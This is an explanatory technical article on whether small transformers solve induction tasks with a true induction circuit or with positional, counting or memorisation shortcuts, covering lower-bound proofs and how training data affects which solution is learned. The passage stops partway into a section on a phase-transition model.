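# How small transformers can pass induction tasks without an induction circuit, and how researchers check

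## The induction task, the circuit it is meant to reveal, and the ways around it

An induction task tests whether a language model can continue a pattern that appeared earlier in its input. The input contains an item A followed by B, then other material, then A again, and the correct prediction is B. The task has become a standard exercise in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which computations a neural network performs internally. It is popular partly because a pair of components in a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, can solve it in two clear steps. This pair is called an induction circuit. A small transformer can pass many versions of the task without this circuit, because several simpler solutions give the same answers, so passing may not mean that the circuit is present.

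### How a transformer moves information

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or arbitrary symbols from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding turns each token into a vector, and each layer then reads from the vector at every position and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding converts the vector at position i into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities for the token at position i+1.

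A transformer has two kinds of component between the embedding and the unembedding. One kind, the attention head, carries information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector at position i, and a key vector and a value vector at every position j. The dot product of the query and each key gives a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head's output at i is the weighted sum of the values. When position j gets most of the weight, researchers say the head "attends" from i to j. A causal mask sets the weight to zero wherever j comes after i, so predictions can't use later tokens. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. The queries and keys determine where it attends, and the values and an output matrix determine what it copies.

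The other kind of component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), also called a feed-forward layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that applies a linear map, then a non-linearity, then another linear map to a single position's vector. It cannot read the vectors at other positions.

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions. Without it, the vector at position 6 can depend only on the token there and on the position number. If two inputs both have "cup" at position 6, but "cup" was followed earlier by "red" in one and by "blue" in the other, the position-wise path (embedding, MLPs, unembedding) makes the same prediction for both and gets at least one wrong. The best it can do is predict whatever tends to follow "cup" in general. MLPs can still contribute a lot to an induction task, but only by processing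 information that attention has already moved to their position.

Attention also needs a way to represent order, since the dot product of two token vectors doesn't depend on where the tokens are in the sequence. Absolute positional encodings give each position its own vector, which the model adds to the token embedding or, in the models of Elhage and colleagues, only to the input of the queries and keys. Relative encodings, such as the popular rotary method, make the attention score depend on the distance between positions i and j.

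A head can learn to attend a fixed number of positions back with absolute as well as relative encodings, though with absolute encodings this may not extend to longer inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that sinusoidal absolute encodings allow it. Suppose one pair of coordinates at position j holds (cos ωj, sin ωj). If the head's weights rotate the pair for the query at position i back by k steps, its dot product with the key at j is cos(ω(i − k − j)), which is largest at j = i − k. Adding up several frequencies ω makes that peak stand out. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) compares two-layer models trained on sequences of length 128 and tested on sequences of length 256. The head that should attend one position back worked poorly beyond about position 100 with absolute encodings, but kept working throughout with relative encodings.

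### The circuit, step by step

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task exactly. For each position i, the model must find the most recent earlier copy of the token at i and output the token right after that copy. If there is no earlier copy, it must output a special "none" symbol.

A common experimental version repeats a block of random tokens of length P, the period. Then the earlier copy of the token at query position i sits at i−P and the answer sits at i−P+1, which is P−1 positions back from the query. The two versions agree as long as no token occurs twice within a block. Here is a case with P = 4 and the query at i = 6:

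| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | fox | cup | red | ten | fox | cup | ? |

A previous-token head in an early layer performs the first step. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies information about that token into the current position's residual stream. At position 3 it attends to position 2 and adds a version of "cup", so the vector at position 3 holds both "red" and "preceded by cup". *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a remapping, in which the head writes "cup" in a different direction of the vector space from the one the embedding uses, so later layers can distinguish "this is cup" from "cup came just before".

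The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 6 comes from the current token, "cup", and its keys come from the "preceded by" information. Position 3 matches, so the head attends from position 6 to position 3, which is i−P+1. It then copies "red" into position 6 and raises the logit of "red", the target at position 7.

The head attends to the token after the earlier "cup", not to the earlier "cup" itself. Copying from the earlier "cup", at position 2, would only produce "cup" again.

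The heads must be in different layers because an attention score depends only on what the two vectors contain when it is computed. Before any attention, "red" at position 3 and "cup" at position 6 have nothing in common to match on, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough. In its construction, the first head can choose its source by relative position alone, and the second by token similarity alone.

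Trained models don't match the diagram exactly. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the early head attended mostly to the previous token, and more weakly to the current token and the token two positions back.

### What counts as an induction head

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit by reading the weights of small models that had attention layers but no MLPs. It appeared in two-layer models but never in one-layer models. That method is hard to apply to large models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. They show a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. A head counts as an induction head if, on the repeat, it attends to "the token which induction would suggest comes next" (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to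 (copying).

In the original, the sentence just before that phrase describes the wrong neighbour if read literally. It refers to tokens "followed by" the current one, but the circuit needs tokens preceded by it. Tom Lieberum, who replicated the finding in public models, describes the behaviour more clearly in a comment that appears with the paper. On A B ... A, the head attends to the earlier B when reading the last A, and the probability of B as the next token increases.

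The test uses random tokens because many heads copy, and some of them attend to whatever would plausibly come next in ordinary text. In a random sequence no continuation is more plausible than another, so those heads gain no advantage. Random tokens do not rule out a head that chooses its source by position, however, and the definition does not require a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues knew this and treated the link between behaviour and mechanism as something to demonstrate. They could do so for the small models from the 2021 work, where every induction head had the matching term in its weights that the circuit predicts. Some later work uses a weaker standard. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies induction heads by a high prefix-matching score alone, on the grounds that nearly all heads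 can copy to some extent, so copying ability does not distinguish the special ones.

### From success to circuit

Written out, the inference from task performance to circuit looks like this:

1. The model succeeds at the induction task.
2. Only an induction circuit could produce that success.
3. Therefore the model contains an induction circuit.

The claim that only an induction circuit can pass the task is too strong in general, though it is defensible in some settings. Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, by which they mean that a model's predictions improve as more of the input becomes available. They wrote of their two-layer attention-only models that "there doesn't seem to really be an alternative mechanism" that could drive this improvement. The only other candidate they considered was plain copying heads, which one-layer models also have without showing the same improvement.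 Their conclusion seems reasonable for models that learn from natural text, where repeats occur at many different distances, and their ablations supported it.

On the synthetic data of Bietti and colleagues, two-layer transformers reached over 99% accuracy on the tokens that called for induction, compared with around 55% for one-layer transformers. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the induction task only if its size (heads times embedding dimension times bits of precision) grows at least in proportion to the length of the input.

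But that proof concerns a model that must be right on every possible input. The data in a small experiment are usually much narrower. The period may never change, the sequences may be short, or the vocabulary may be tiny. Each restriction allows a solution that would fail on the general task.

The simplest way around the circuit is a fixed-offset head, which always attends k positions back. If every sequence has P = 4, a head with k = 3 will find "red" from position 6 and the right token from each position in the rest of the repeat. It needs only one layer and never compares tokens. A previous-token head is the same mechanism with k = 1, so a model that can learn that first half of the induction circuit could learn a fixed-offset head instead and skip the second half.

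A position map ties each absolute query position to one absolute source position, and the distance between the two can vary. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In its task, a trigger token appears twice, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. Each training sequence has ℓ filler tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is therefore at position T = 2ℓ+3 and the answer is at (T+1)/2. With ℓ = 3 the model should attend from position 9 to position 5, and with ℓ = 5 from position 13 to position 7. These offsets are 4 and 6, so no single offset works for both, but a lookup from T to (T+1)/2 is enough for perfect training accuracy.

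Even if the period P varies between sequences and can't be inferred from the query position, a model might infer it from another cue, such as the position of a separator token, and then copy the token P−1 positions back for the rest of the sequence. The model would make any comparison this requires only once, and would not use the current token to choose which token to copy.

Elimination predicts the next token from how often each token has appeared, without finding the source or using token order. Suppose each block contains the same four tokens once each. By position 6 in the example, "fox" and "cup" have appeared twice, and "red" and "ten" once. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole input picks up those proportions, and an MLP can turn them into a guess between "red" and "ten". One position later, only "ten" is left, so the prediction is certain.

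A model can also pass the task from memory. If the test sequences come from a pool it saw in training, its weights may already store the continuations. The models of Bietti and colleagues learned a coarse table of which token usually follows which before they formed any induction head. Weights can also store whole passages. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which the attention heads of a 160-million-parameter language model were frozen during further training. The model still memorised an average of 40 tokens of a recurring sequence, about 80% of what it memorised when all its weights could change.

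Local mixing is a different case because the model may really be matching tokens. Some architectures pass information between neighbouring positions without attention, for instance through a short convolution, a learned filter that combines each position with the few before it. Position 3 then carries the information "preceded by cup" from the start, and a single attention head can do the matching without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues deliberately added local mixing by blending each key with the key one position earlier, and one-layer transformers then showed the in-context learning that they otherwise lack. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that Mamba, a competitor to the transformer, relies on its short convolutions to tie a key to its value in a closely related recall task, which could not be seen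 from its accuracy on the task.

A standard transformer can compare tokens properly without using the two-head circuit described above. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of what they call pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. In this mechanism, an early head attends from the query position to the earlier copy of the same token, position 2 in the example, and brings back its positional encoding. A later head shifts that encoding forward by one and attends to position 3. The later head has the attention pattern expected of an induction head, but the mechanism uses no previous-token head.

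## What can be scored without matching tokens: calculations and proofs

Simple arithmetic gives the highest score a model could get on an induction task using a given kind of information. Suppose each 32-token sequence consists of a new random block of 8 distinct tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 20, that appears four times in a row. The score is the model's accuracy on the 24 tokens after the first block. Mooraj, in *Mechanistic Analysis of Induction in a Tiny Transformer*, trained a small transformer on sequences of this size, with the same vocabulary size. There are about 5 billion possible blocks (20 × 19 × … × 13), so memorising them would help a model very little.

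### What each kind of information is worth

The position-wise path receives only the current token and its position. If the current token is "cup", the next one can't be "cup", because the tokens in a block are distinct. The other 19 tokens are equally likely at every position, because the blocks are random. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1/19, or about 5%.

Attention can collect the set of tokens seen so far. After one block this set has exactly 8 members, and the target is one of them. Ruling out the current token leaves 7 candidates, for an accuracy of 1/7. Ruling out the two tokens before it as well leaves 5, for 1/5. A model that rules out the last m tokens, counting the current one, can reach 1/(8 − m), and at m = 7 only the target is left.

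| What the model uses | Candidates left | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current token and position | 19 | 5.3% |
| Tokens seen, minus the current one | 7 | 14.3% |
| Tokens seen, minus the current one and the two before it | 5 | 20% |
| Current token, and token counts over the whole input | between 7 and 1 | 34.2% |
| Tokens seen, minus the last seven | 1 | 100% |
| The token 7 positions back | 1 | 100% |
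| The token after the earlier copy of the current one | 1, if there is an earlier copy | about 96% |

Two heads in a single layer can do the full elimination. One attends evenly to positions 1 to 8, so its output is the average of the block's token vectors. The other attends evenly to the last seven positions. Eight times the first average minus seven times the second is exactly the vector of the missing token, which is the target. Both heads attend based on position alone, and the model needs no MLP. A fixed-offset head that copies from seven positions back is simpler, but training doesn't always find the simplest solution, and a model in one of the later case studies relies partly on elimination.

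A model that only counts tokens over the whole input averages 34% over the three repeats. Its predictions are poor at the start of a block and certain at the end.

Matching gets less than 100% because of the first scored prediction, which the model makes at position 8. The token there is the last of the first block, so it has no earlier copy, and under Sanford and colleagues' definition the right output would be "none". A model that only matches therefore gets 23 of the 24 predictions right and has to guess the other. A model with a perfect score must be using something besides matching at least once. If the scoring starts one token later, matching also reaches 100%, and the score can't distinguish it from copying by position or from elimination.

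So a perfect score on this task does not show that a model matches tokens. The figures are more useful for ruling out explanations of how it works. A model that scores 30% must be using more information than which tokens have appeared and what the last three were, whatever its attention patterns.

### When tokens can recur within a block

If each of the 8 tokens is drawn independently, a block can repeat a token, and about 80% of blocks will. The limit for the position-wise path drops slightly, to 1/20. Elimination by set becomes less accurate because the target may also be among the last seven tokens, and then no token is missing. The target differs from all seven with probability (19/20)⁷, about 70%, and guessing in the remaining cases brings the best accuracy to about 75%.

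The two-head subtraction still reaches 100% because it works with counts rather than sets. If "cup" occurs twice in the block and once in the last seven tokens, one "cup" is left over. Copying the token seven positions back also still works every time.

When tokens can repeat within a block, matching on a single token doesn't always give the right prediction. The most recent earlier copy of the current token may be at a different place in the block, with a different token after it. From position 9 onward, a head that always follows the most recent copy would be right about 71% of the time. Matching on two or three tokens in a row would fix most of these errors. Allowing repeats lowers the score of the mechanism that the task is supposed to detect but leaves the fixed-offset head at 100%.

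Varying the block length hurts the fixed-offset head more. *1 layer induction heads and some research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses blocks of 16 to 48 tokens and a vocabulary of 256. It argues that a model can predict the repeats only by copying from the earlier occurrence of the pattern. A reader objected that a model need only infer the block length and reuse the first block. The author accepted this as a point about the data, but replied that the question was which circuit the model uses. The post's ordinary one-layer model ended at a loss of about 2.8, equivalent to choosing among about 16 equally likely tokens, which is much better than choosing among 256. The author attributes this to attention over a broad band of positions roughly one block back, which involves no matching.

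### A lower bound for one layer

Each of these calculations covers one strategy, but Sanford and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to every one-layer transformer. To solve the induction task, a one-layer model with h heads, width m and p bits of precision must have a size, h × m × p, at least proportional to the input length n. The proof needs only three symbols (0, 1 and ?).

Precision counts towards size because a model can use it as memory. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) shows that a one-layer model with one head, whose value vector is a single number, can check whether two b-bit strings are equal with about b/2 bits of precision, but not with slightly fewer.

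The proof uses a transformer to solve a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has k bits, f₁ to f_k. Bob has a number between 1 and k, and wants the bit with that number. Alice can send Bob one message, without knowing which bit he wants. The message must be at least k bits long. If it were shorter, two different bit strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get the wrong answer for one of them whenever he wanted a bit where they differ.

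Suppose now that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob can use it as follows.

1. They write an input together, of the form e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?, with length n = 2k + 1. Alice fills in her bits. Bob puts "?" just before the bit he wants and 0 in his other slots. If Alice's bits are 1011 and Bob wants the second, the input is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?. The correct induction output at the final "?" is the token after the earlier "?", which is Bob's bit.
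2. At the final position, each head outputs a weighted average of the form (A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B). Z_A is the sum of e^score over Alice's positions, and A is the same sum with each term multiplied by its value vector. B and Z_B are the sums for Bob's positions and the final "?". Each term depends on one token, its position, and the final "?", which both people know in advance. So Alice can compute A and Z_A without seeing any of Bob's tokens.
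3. Alice sends A/Z_A, which has m entries, and the logarithm of Z_A, which is one number. Sanford and colleagues show that rounding each to 3p bits is accurate enough. Over all the heads, her message has at most C × h × m × p bits, where C is a constant.
4. Bob adds his own sums, runs the rest of the model at the final position, and reads off the bit.

No message shorter than k bits can work, so C × h × m × p must be at least k, which is (n − 1)/2. A bigger MLP doesn't avoid this bound, because the MLP is used only in step 4, where Bob can do unlimited computation. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same reduction for a task where a model must follow an edge of a graph, and Alice's bits determine where the edges lead.

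Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision proportional to log n, as long as the vocabulary has no more than n tokens. Increasing n from a thousand to a million multiplies the one-layer minimum by a thousand but only doubles the precision that two layers need.

Step 2 of the argument fails if there is a second layer. The first layer can copy Bob's "?" into the next position, where Alice's bit is, and then Alice can't compute her part of the second layer's sums on her own. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) notes that this kind of communication argument can't give a similar bound for two layers.

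### What the bound means for a tiny model

A model with 4 heads, width 64 and 32-bit numbers has a product of 4 × 64 × 32 = 8,192, while the input in the worked example has 32 tokens. Sanford and colleagues don't specify the constant, but it would have to be implausibly small for the theorem to exclude this model. With 16 dimensions per head, as is usual when 4 heads share a width of 64, the product would still be 2,048.

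Later papers give constants. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) limits Alice's message to at most 3 × h × m × p bits. With that bound, the theorem would first exclude the 4-head model at inputs of about 49,000 tokens. Hampe and colleagues also study a closely related task, in which the input lists pairs of keys and values and then repeats one key. For a vocabulary of N tokens, they prove that h × m × p must be at least (1/3) N log₂ N. This excludes the 4-head model only when N exceeds about 2,200, which is still far above 20.

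They also show how a model with one attention layer can solve this task. Each token's attention score encodes which token it is, and each value vector encodes only a position. The head's output then has one coordinate per position, and the size of each coordinate shows which token was there. This single vector contains the whole input, so the MLPs can look up the answer in it. The width must be one more than the input length, so a width of 33 would be enough for 32 tokens. It is less clear whether an MLP of ordinary size could do the lookup, because the construction lets the MLPs grow with the vocabulary. A model like this would actually compare tokens, but it would do so in its MLPs, without an induction circuit.

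With 10 pairs and a vocabulary of 20, the best one-layer models trained by Hampe and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 21.7%. If the values are uniformly random, always answering with the most common value in the list would score about 21.8%. The simplest explanation is that these models learned to count values and never used the key, though the match could be a coincidence.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also found one-layer models failing on inputs far shorter than any for which failure has been proved. Their task was to check whether a string of two kinds of bracket, nested at most two deep, is balanced, and the bound they prove for it is also close to linear in the input length. One-layer models of width 256 were nearly perfect up to length 100 and struggled beyond that, while two-layer models of width 64 handled length 400. With 32-bit numbers, even a single head of width 256 would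 satisfy the bound up to about 36,000 symbols. So a model's failure in training isn't evidence that the bound applies, and its success at short lengths is consistent with the bound.

The proof by Sanford and colleagues also requires that Bob could want any bit, which a periodic dataset doesn't allow. If the period is fixed, the source of each prediction is always the same distance back, so Alice knows which bit Bob wants and can send just that one. Her message no longer has to grow with the input, and a small one-layer model can get every answer right by using a fixed-offset head.

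A proof about exact success also doesn't limit average accuracy. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) does prove an average-case bound, for the related task of composing two functions. For example, the input might list people's mothers and people's professions, then ask for the profession of John's mother. With n people, a single layer must sometimes be wrong if h(m + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, and the proof gives a minimum error rate. For the 4-head model, the bound applies from around 850 people, and the minimum error rate it gives is never more than one third.

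Some bounds apply at toy sizes, but they are for harder tasks. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove that a one-layer model with k heads and no MLP can't solve a version of the induction task with k + 1 hops, however large its width or precision. In a multi-hop task, the model finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, then finds what followed that token, and so on. The proof builds inputs from k + 1 independent bits, so that the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Once the softmax denominators are multiplied out, every term in the model's decision involves at most k of the bits. Each term therefore cancels when summed over all inputs with opposite signs for odd and even counts, but a correct model would need a positive total. For example, a model with four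 heads can't solve the five-hop task on inputs of 19 tokens. For the ordinary one-hop task, the result implies only that the model needs at least one head.

### Can a task force a circuit to form?

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) claims most strongly that a model that succeeds at an induction task must have an induction circuit. Christensen and Smith fill a sequence with random tokens and insert a special token s at a random place and again at the end. The model must predict the token that followed the first s. They write that this "forces the model to form an induction-head", because information has to move from the first s to the token after it, and from there to the final s. Their model has two attention layers with one head each, width 16 and no MLPs. The sequences have 64 tokens, from a vocabulary of 128.

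Random placement rules out two shortcuts. A fixed-offset head fails because the distance from the final s to the answer changes from sequence to sequence, and a position map fails because the query is always at position 64 while the source moves. Elimination also fails, since the tokens don't come from a closed set that the model has to use up. A model that couldn't locate the first s would do best by naming the most common token in the sequence, which would be right roughly 5% of the time.

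The lower bound doesn't exclude a one-layer solution to this task, so there is no proof that two steps are necessary at this size. In the INDEX argument, Alice would hold about 31 tokens of 7 bits each, or about 217 bits, and a one-layer model with a single head of width 16 and 32-bit numbers would let her send around 1,500 bits. The one-layer construction of Hampe and colleagues wouldn't fit, though, because it needs MLPs and a width greater than 64.

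Even a proof that two layers are necessary wouldn't show which two-layer solution the model uses. Bhattamishra and colleagues construct a different two-layer solution for a task that includes this kind of recall. Their first layer finds the matching item and fetches the position of its answer, and the second layer attends to that position. No information passes from the first s to the token after it, so the claim that the task is "only solvable" by the two moves is wrong for transformers in general. The claim is more defensible for this model because its positional encodings enter only the queries and keys, so a head has no direct way to copy a position from one place to another.

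A more serious gap is that s is always the same token, so the model never has to compare the current token with earlier ones. It only has to mark whatever comes after s and then find the mark. The weights that Christensen and Smith recovered fit this description. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple parts and tests which parts the output depends on. In the first head's value matrix, they found one such part, active only at the first s. Such a part can write in only one direction, which is enough to indicate "s came just before" but not to give each of 128 possible predecessors its own label. The second head's value matrix, which has to distinguish the possible answers, needed 11 parts.

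The model seems to use the two steps that Christensen and Smith expected. When they removed the positional information from the query at the token after s, that token's attention to s fell from 1.0 to 0.09. But this evidence comes from examining the model, and success on the task alone would not have been enough to show it. A claim that the circuit appears reliably is easier to support than a claim that the task requires it. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that on its benchmark, models with 2 to 32 layers developed both heads in every setting where they solved the task, and that one-layer models never solved it. In Christensen and Smith's task, choosing a different repeated token for each sequence would at least make the model compare tokens.

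## Theory of training: when gradient descent picks position over content

Proofs and calculations showing that a solution exists don't show that a model will learn it. If a positional shortcut and token matching both get every training example right, which one the model learns depends on how training changes the weights. The standard training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Kawata and colleagues prove, for a very simple model, that the solution it learns depends on how much the training sequences vary in length.

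### A task with two perfect solutions

In the trigger task, the two runs of filler tokens in a training sequence always have the same length ℓ, though ℓ may vary between sequences. A model can therefore get every training example right either by mapping the query position T to position (T + 1)/2 or by finding the token that came after the trigger.

The two solutions disagree only when the fillers are unequal. Here is a training sequence with ℓ = 3, and a test sequence of the same total length with fillers of 1 and 5:

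| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | filler | filler | filler | trigger | **answer** | filler | filler | filler | trigger |
| Test | filler | trigger | **answer** | filler | filler | filler | filler | filler | trigger |

From position 9, the position map attends to position 5 both in training and on the test sequence. This gives the correct answer in training but copies a filler on the test sequence. Induction instead attends to position 3 on the test sequence and gets the answer.

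The model has one attention layer. Its vector at each position has three separate blocks for the position number, the current token and the previous token. The third block provides the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply, so one layer is enough for induction. Training changes two matrices. The value matrix turns whatever the model attends to into logits, and the key-query matrix sets the attention scores. Both start at zero, and training consists of one gradient step on the value matrix followed by one on the key-query matrix.

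### Both solutions in one matrix

Before training, the model attends equally to all T positions. The answer token is always in the input, while any other filler token appears only by chance. The gradient step on the value matrix therefore produces a crude copying rule, in which each token in the input raises its own logit.

Once this rule is in place, the loss falls if the query position attends more to the position that holds the answer. The step on the key-query matrix does this by linking the features of the query vector to the features of the vector at the answer. Suppose ℓ = 3 and the trigger is "cup". The query vector contains "position 9" and "this is cup", and the vector at the answer contains "position 5" and "preceded by cup". (It also contains the answer token, but that is random and averages out.) This gives four links:

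| Feature of the query | Feature of the source | What the link does alone |
|---|---|---|
| position 9 | position 5 | position map |
| this is cup | preceded by cup | token matching |
| this is cup | position 5 | attends to position 5 from anywhere |
| position 9 | preceded by cup | finds the token after "cup", but only from position 9 |

Kawata and colleagues omit the two mixed links from their informal explanation of the result but include them in the proof. The step also creates links to position 6, because the previous-token block there contains the answer.

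A single step therefore produces both solutions in the same matrix. On a training sequence, the positional link and the matching link both raise the score of position 5, because it is also the position preceded by "cup". On the test sequence above, the positional link still raises the score of position 5, but the matching link raises the score of position 3. The learning rate in the theorem is large enough that the softmax gives nearly all of the attention to a position with a clearly higher score, so the stronger link determines the output.

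Now let ℓ vary evenly from 3 to 8. Every sequence that uses "cup" as its trigger still strengthens the same matching link, but each length strengthens a different positional link: 9 to 5 for ℓ = 3, 11 to 6 for ℓ = 4, and so on up to 19 to 10 for ℓ = 8. Each of these six positional links gets a contribution from only a sixth of the sequences. Kawata and colleagues show this effect in the learned weights of a model with 16 tokens, two of them triggers. When ℓ is always 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 is strong and the matching links are comparatively weak. When ℓ varies from 3 to 8, the positional links are spread out and faint, and the matching links dominate.

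Varying the length never makes the position map wrong on a training sequence, so a model could learn all six positional links and still score 100%. The variety only makes the shortcut slower to learn than matching. Including unequal fillers in training is a stronger safeguard because it would make the shortcut fail.

### The max-sum ratio

The theorem measures variety with a quantity called the max-sum ratio. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ, the ratio is

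R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ),

where the maximum and the sum run over all lengths in the data. The numerator tracks the strongest positional link, and the denominator tracks the matching link, which accumulates over all lengths. The division by ℓ comes from the even attention at the start of training. In a longer sequence the answer receives a smaller share of that attention, so it contributes less to the gradient.

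When all lengths are equally common, their shares cancel out of the ratio. For lengths 3 to 8, the ratio is 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or about 0.27.

| Filler lengths, equally common | Number of lengths | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 8 | 6 | 0.27 |
| 3 to 13 | 11 | 0.20 |
| 10 to 15 | 6 | 0.20 |

Kawata and colleagues prove that the threshold for this ratio is inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers. If the ratio is far enough below the threshold, the trained model gives the right answer for every combination of filler lengths that fits in its maximum input. If the ratio is far enough above it, the model fails on some sequences. The proof constructs one by using the same token for every filler, and the model outputs that token instead of the answer. The theorem doesn't give the constants, and there may be a gap between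 the two guarantees.

The number of triggers matters because each trigger needs its own matching link. With four triggers, only a quarter of the sequences strengthen each matching link, while all the sequences of a given length strengthen the same positional link. If the constant were exactly 1, the threshold for four triggers would be 0.25. Lengths 3 to 8 would then narrowly fail and lengths 10 to 15 would pass, although both ranges contain six lengths.

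Longer sequences can therefore help more than a wider range of lengths. With ten triggers and the same constant, the ratio must be at most 0.1. An even distribution that starts at length 1 must extend to length 12,367 to meet this limit, while one that starts at 10 only has to extend to 26. In general, the width needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers if the range starts at 1, but only linearly if the shortest length grows in proportion to the number of triggers.

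Long sequences need more compute, however, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues derive the distribution that needs the least compute while keeping the ratio at or below 1 divided by the number of triggers. In this distribution, each length's probability is proportional to the length, up to a maximum equal to the number of triggers. For four triggers, 10% of sequences have ℓ = 1, 20% have ℓ = 2, 30% have ℓ = 3 and 40% have ℓ = 4. Every q_ℓ/ℓ is then the same, so no positional link is stronger than the others.

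This recipe minimises the computation per sequence, not the number of sequences needed. It always includes fillers of length 1, although the proof of the threshold assumes lengths of at least 4. The advice to make longer sequences more common therefore seems sounder than the exact percentages.

### Experiments and the errors they predict

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model on many length ranges between 3 and 15, with 8,192 examples for each range. They tested it on 1,024 sequences with unequal fillers. Each test sequence had a total length that could occur in training, so the query position was familiar and using the position map would produce a specific wrong answer. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest training length increased. With more triggers, the model needed a wider range of training lengths to succeed, as the theory predicts.

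The theory also predicts where the model will attend when it answers incorrectly. Suppose a model trained on lengths 3 to 8 gets a sequence with fillers of length 2 and 10, so the query is at position 15 and the answer is at position 4.

- The position map attends to (15 + 1)/2 = 8, where the answer would be if the fillers were equal.
- The other error is to attend to position 5, the earliest place where an answer appeared in training, whatever the query position. It comes from the mixed link between "this is cup" and a fixed source position, which is strongest for the shortest length.

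Both errors occurred, and both became rarer as the longest training length increased. The position-map error was most common when the range of lengths was narrow. These counts slightly overstate how often the model made these errors, because they include cases where the token at the wrong position happened to be the right answer.

A second experiment used a more ordinary transformer with three layers, one attention head per layer, and MLPs. It had no previous-token block, and all its weights were trained together on 32,768 examples using AdamW, a common refinement of gradient descent. More varied lengths again led to higher accuracy on unequal fillers and fewer positional errors, but the transition was less sharp. Training stopped as soon as accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shortcut would have faded or become entrenched with more training.

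High accuracy on these tests shows that a model uses content, but not that it compares tokens. The fillers never include a trigger, so a model can succeed by attending to the token after any trigger, without checking that the trigger matches the current one. The three-layer experiment had only one trigger, so no comparison was necessary, as in the task of Christensen and Smith.

The evidence is better for the one-layer model, because the derivation shows a separate link between each trigger and its own "preceded by" feature. But those links exist only for the triggers used in training, so the model would have no link for an ordinary filler token that took the role of the trigger at test time. What Kawata and colleagues call an induction head generalises to new positions but not to new repeated tokens, whereas the usual test for induction heads repeats random tokens.

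### How far the one-step theory reaches

The previous-token block makes induction easier to learn. Without it, a standard transformer must first learn a previous-token head, while a position map needs only one head. The theorem therefore better fits a model with built-in local mixing, and it probably understates how readily a standard transformer learns the positional shortcut. It is reassuring that varied lengths still helped in the three-layer experiment, which did not use the block.

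Taking only one step per matrix is a bigger simplification. The order of the steps can't be reversed in this model, because while all the values are zero, changing the attention doesn't affect the output, so the key-query matrix gets no gradient. Some evidence suggests that the same order matters elsewhere. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) study a one-layer transformer that must detect whether a particular symbol occurs in a string. They prove that one attention step followed by full training of the output layer can't learn the task for every choice of symbol, but that training succeeds with one output step, then an attention step, then full training of the output layer. When they trained both parts together, the output weights also began to separate the symbols before attention did.

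This supports the order that Kawata and colleagues chose, but for a task without copying or matching. It also doesn't show what happens after the first steps, when a solution that already works can affect how much the others still have to learn.

The theory covers only absolute positions, and Kawata and colleagues leave relative encodings as an open question. With a relative encoding, the natural shortcut is a fixed-offset head, which works only if ℓ never varies. Their derivation of the max-sum ratio doesn't cover that case, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold.

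### An earlier case: the amount of data

The quantity of training data, as well as its variety, can affect whether a model learns to use position or content. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) calculate the effect of quantity in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. Their model is a single attention layer whose queries and keys share one trained vector of weights. The inputs are "sentences" of two tokens, each a random vector with d entries.

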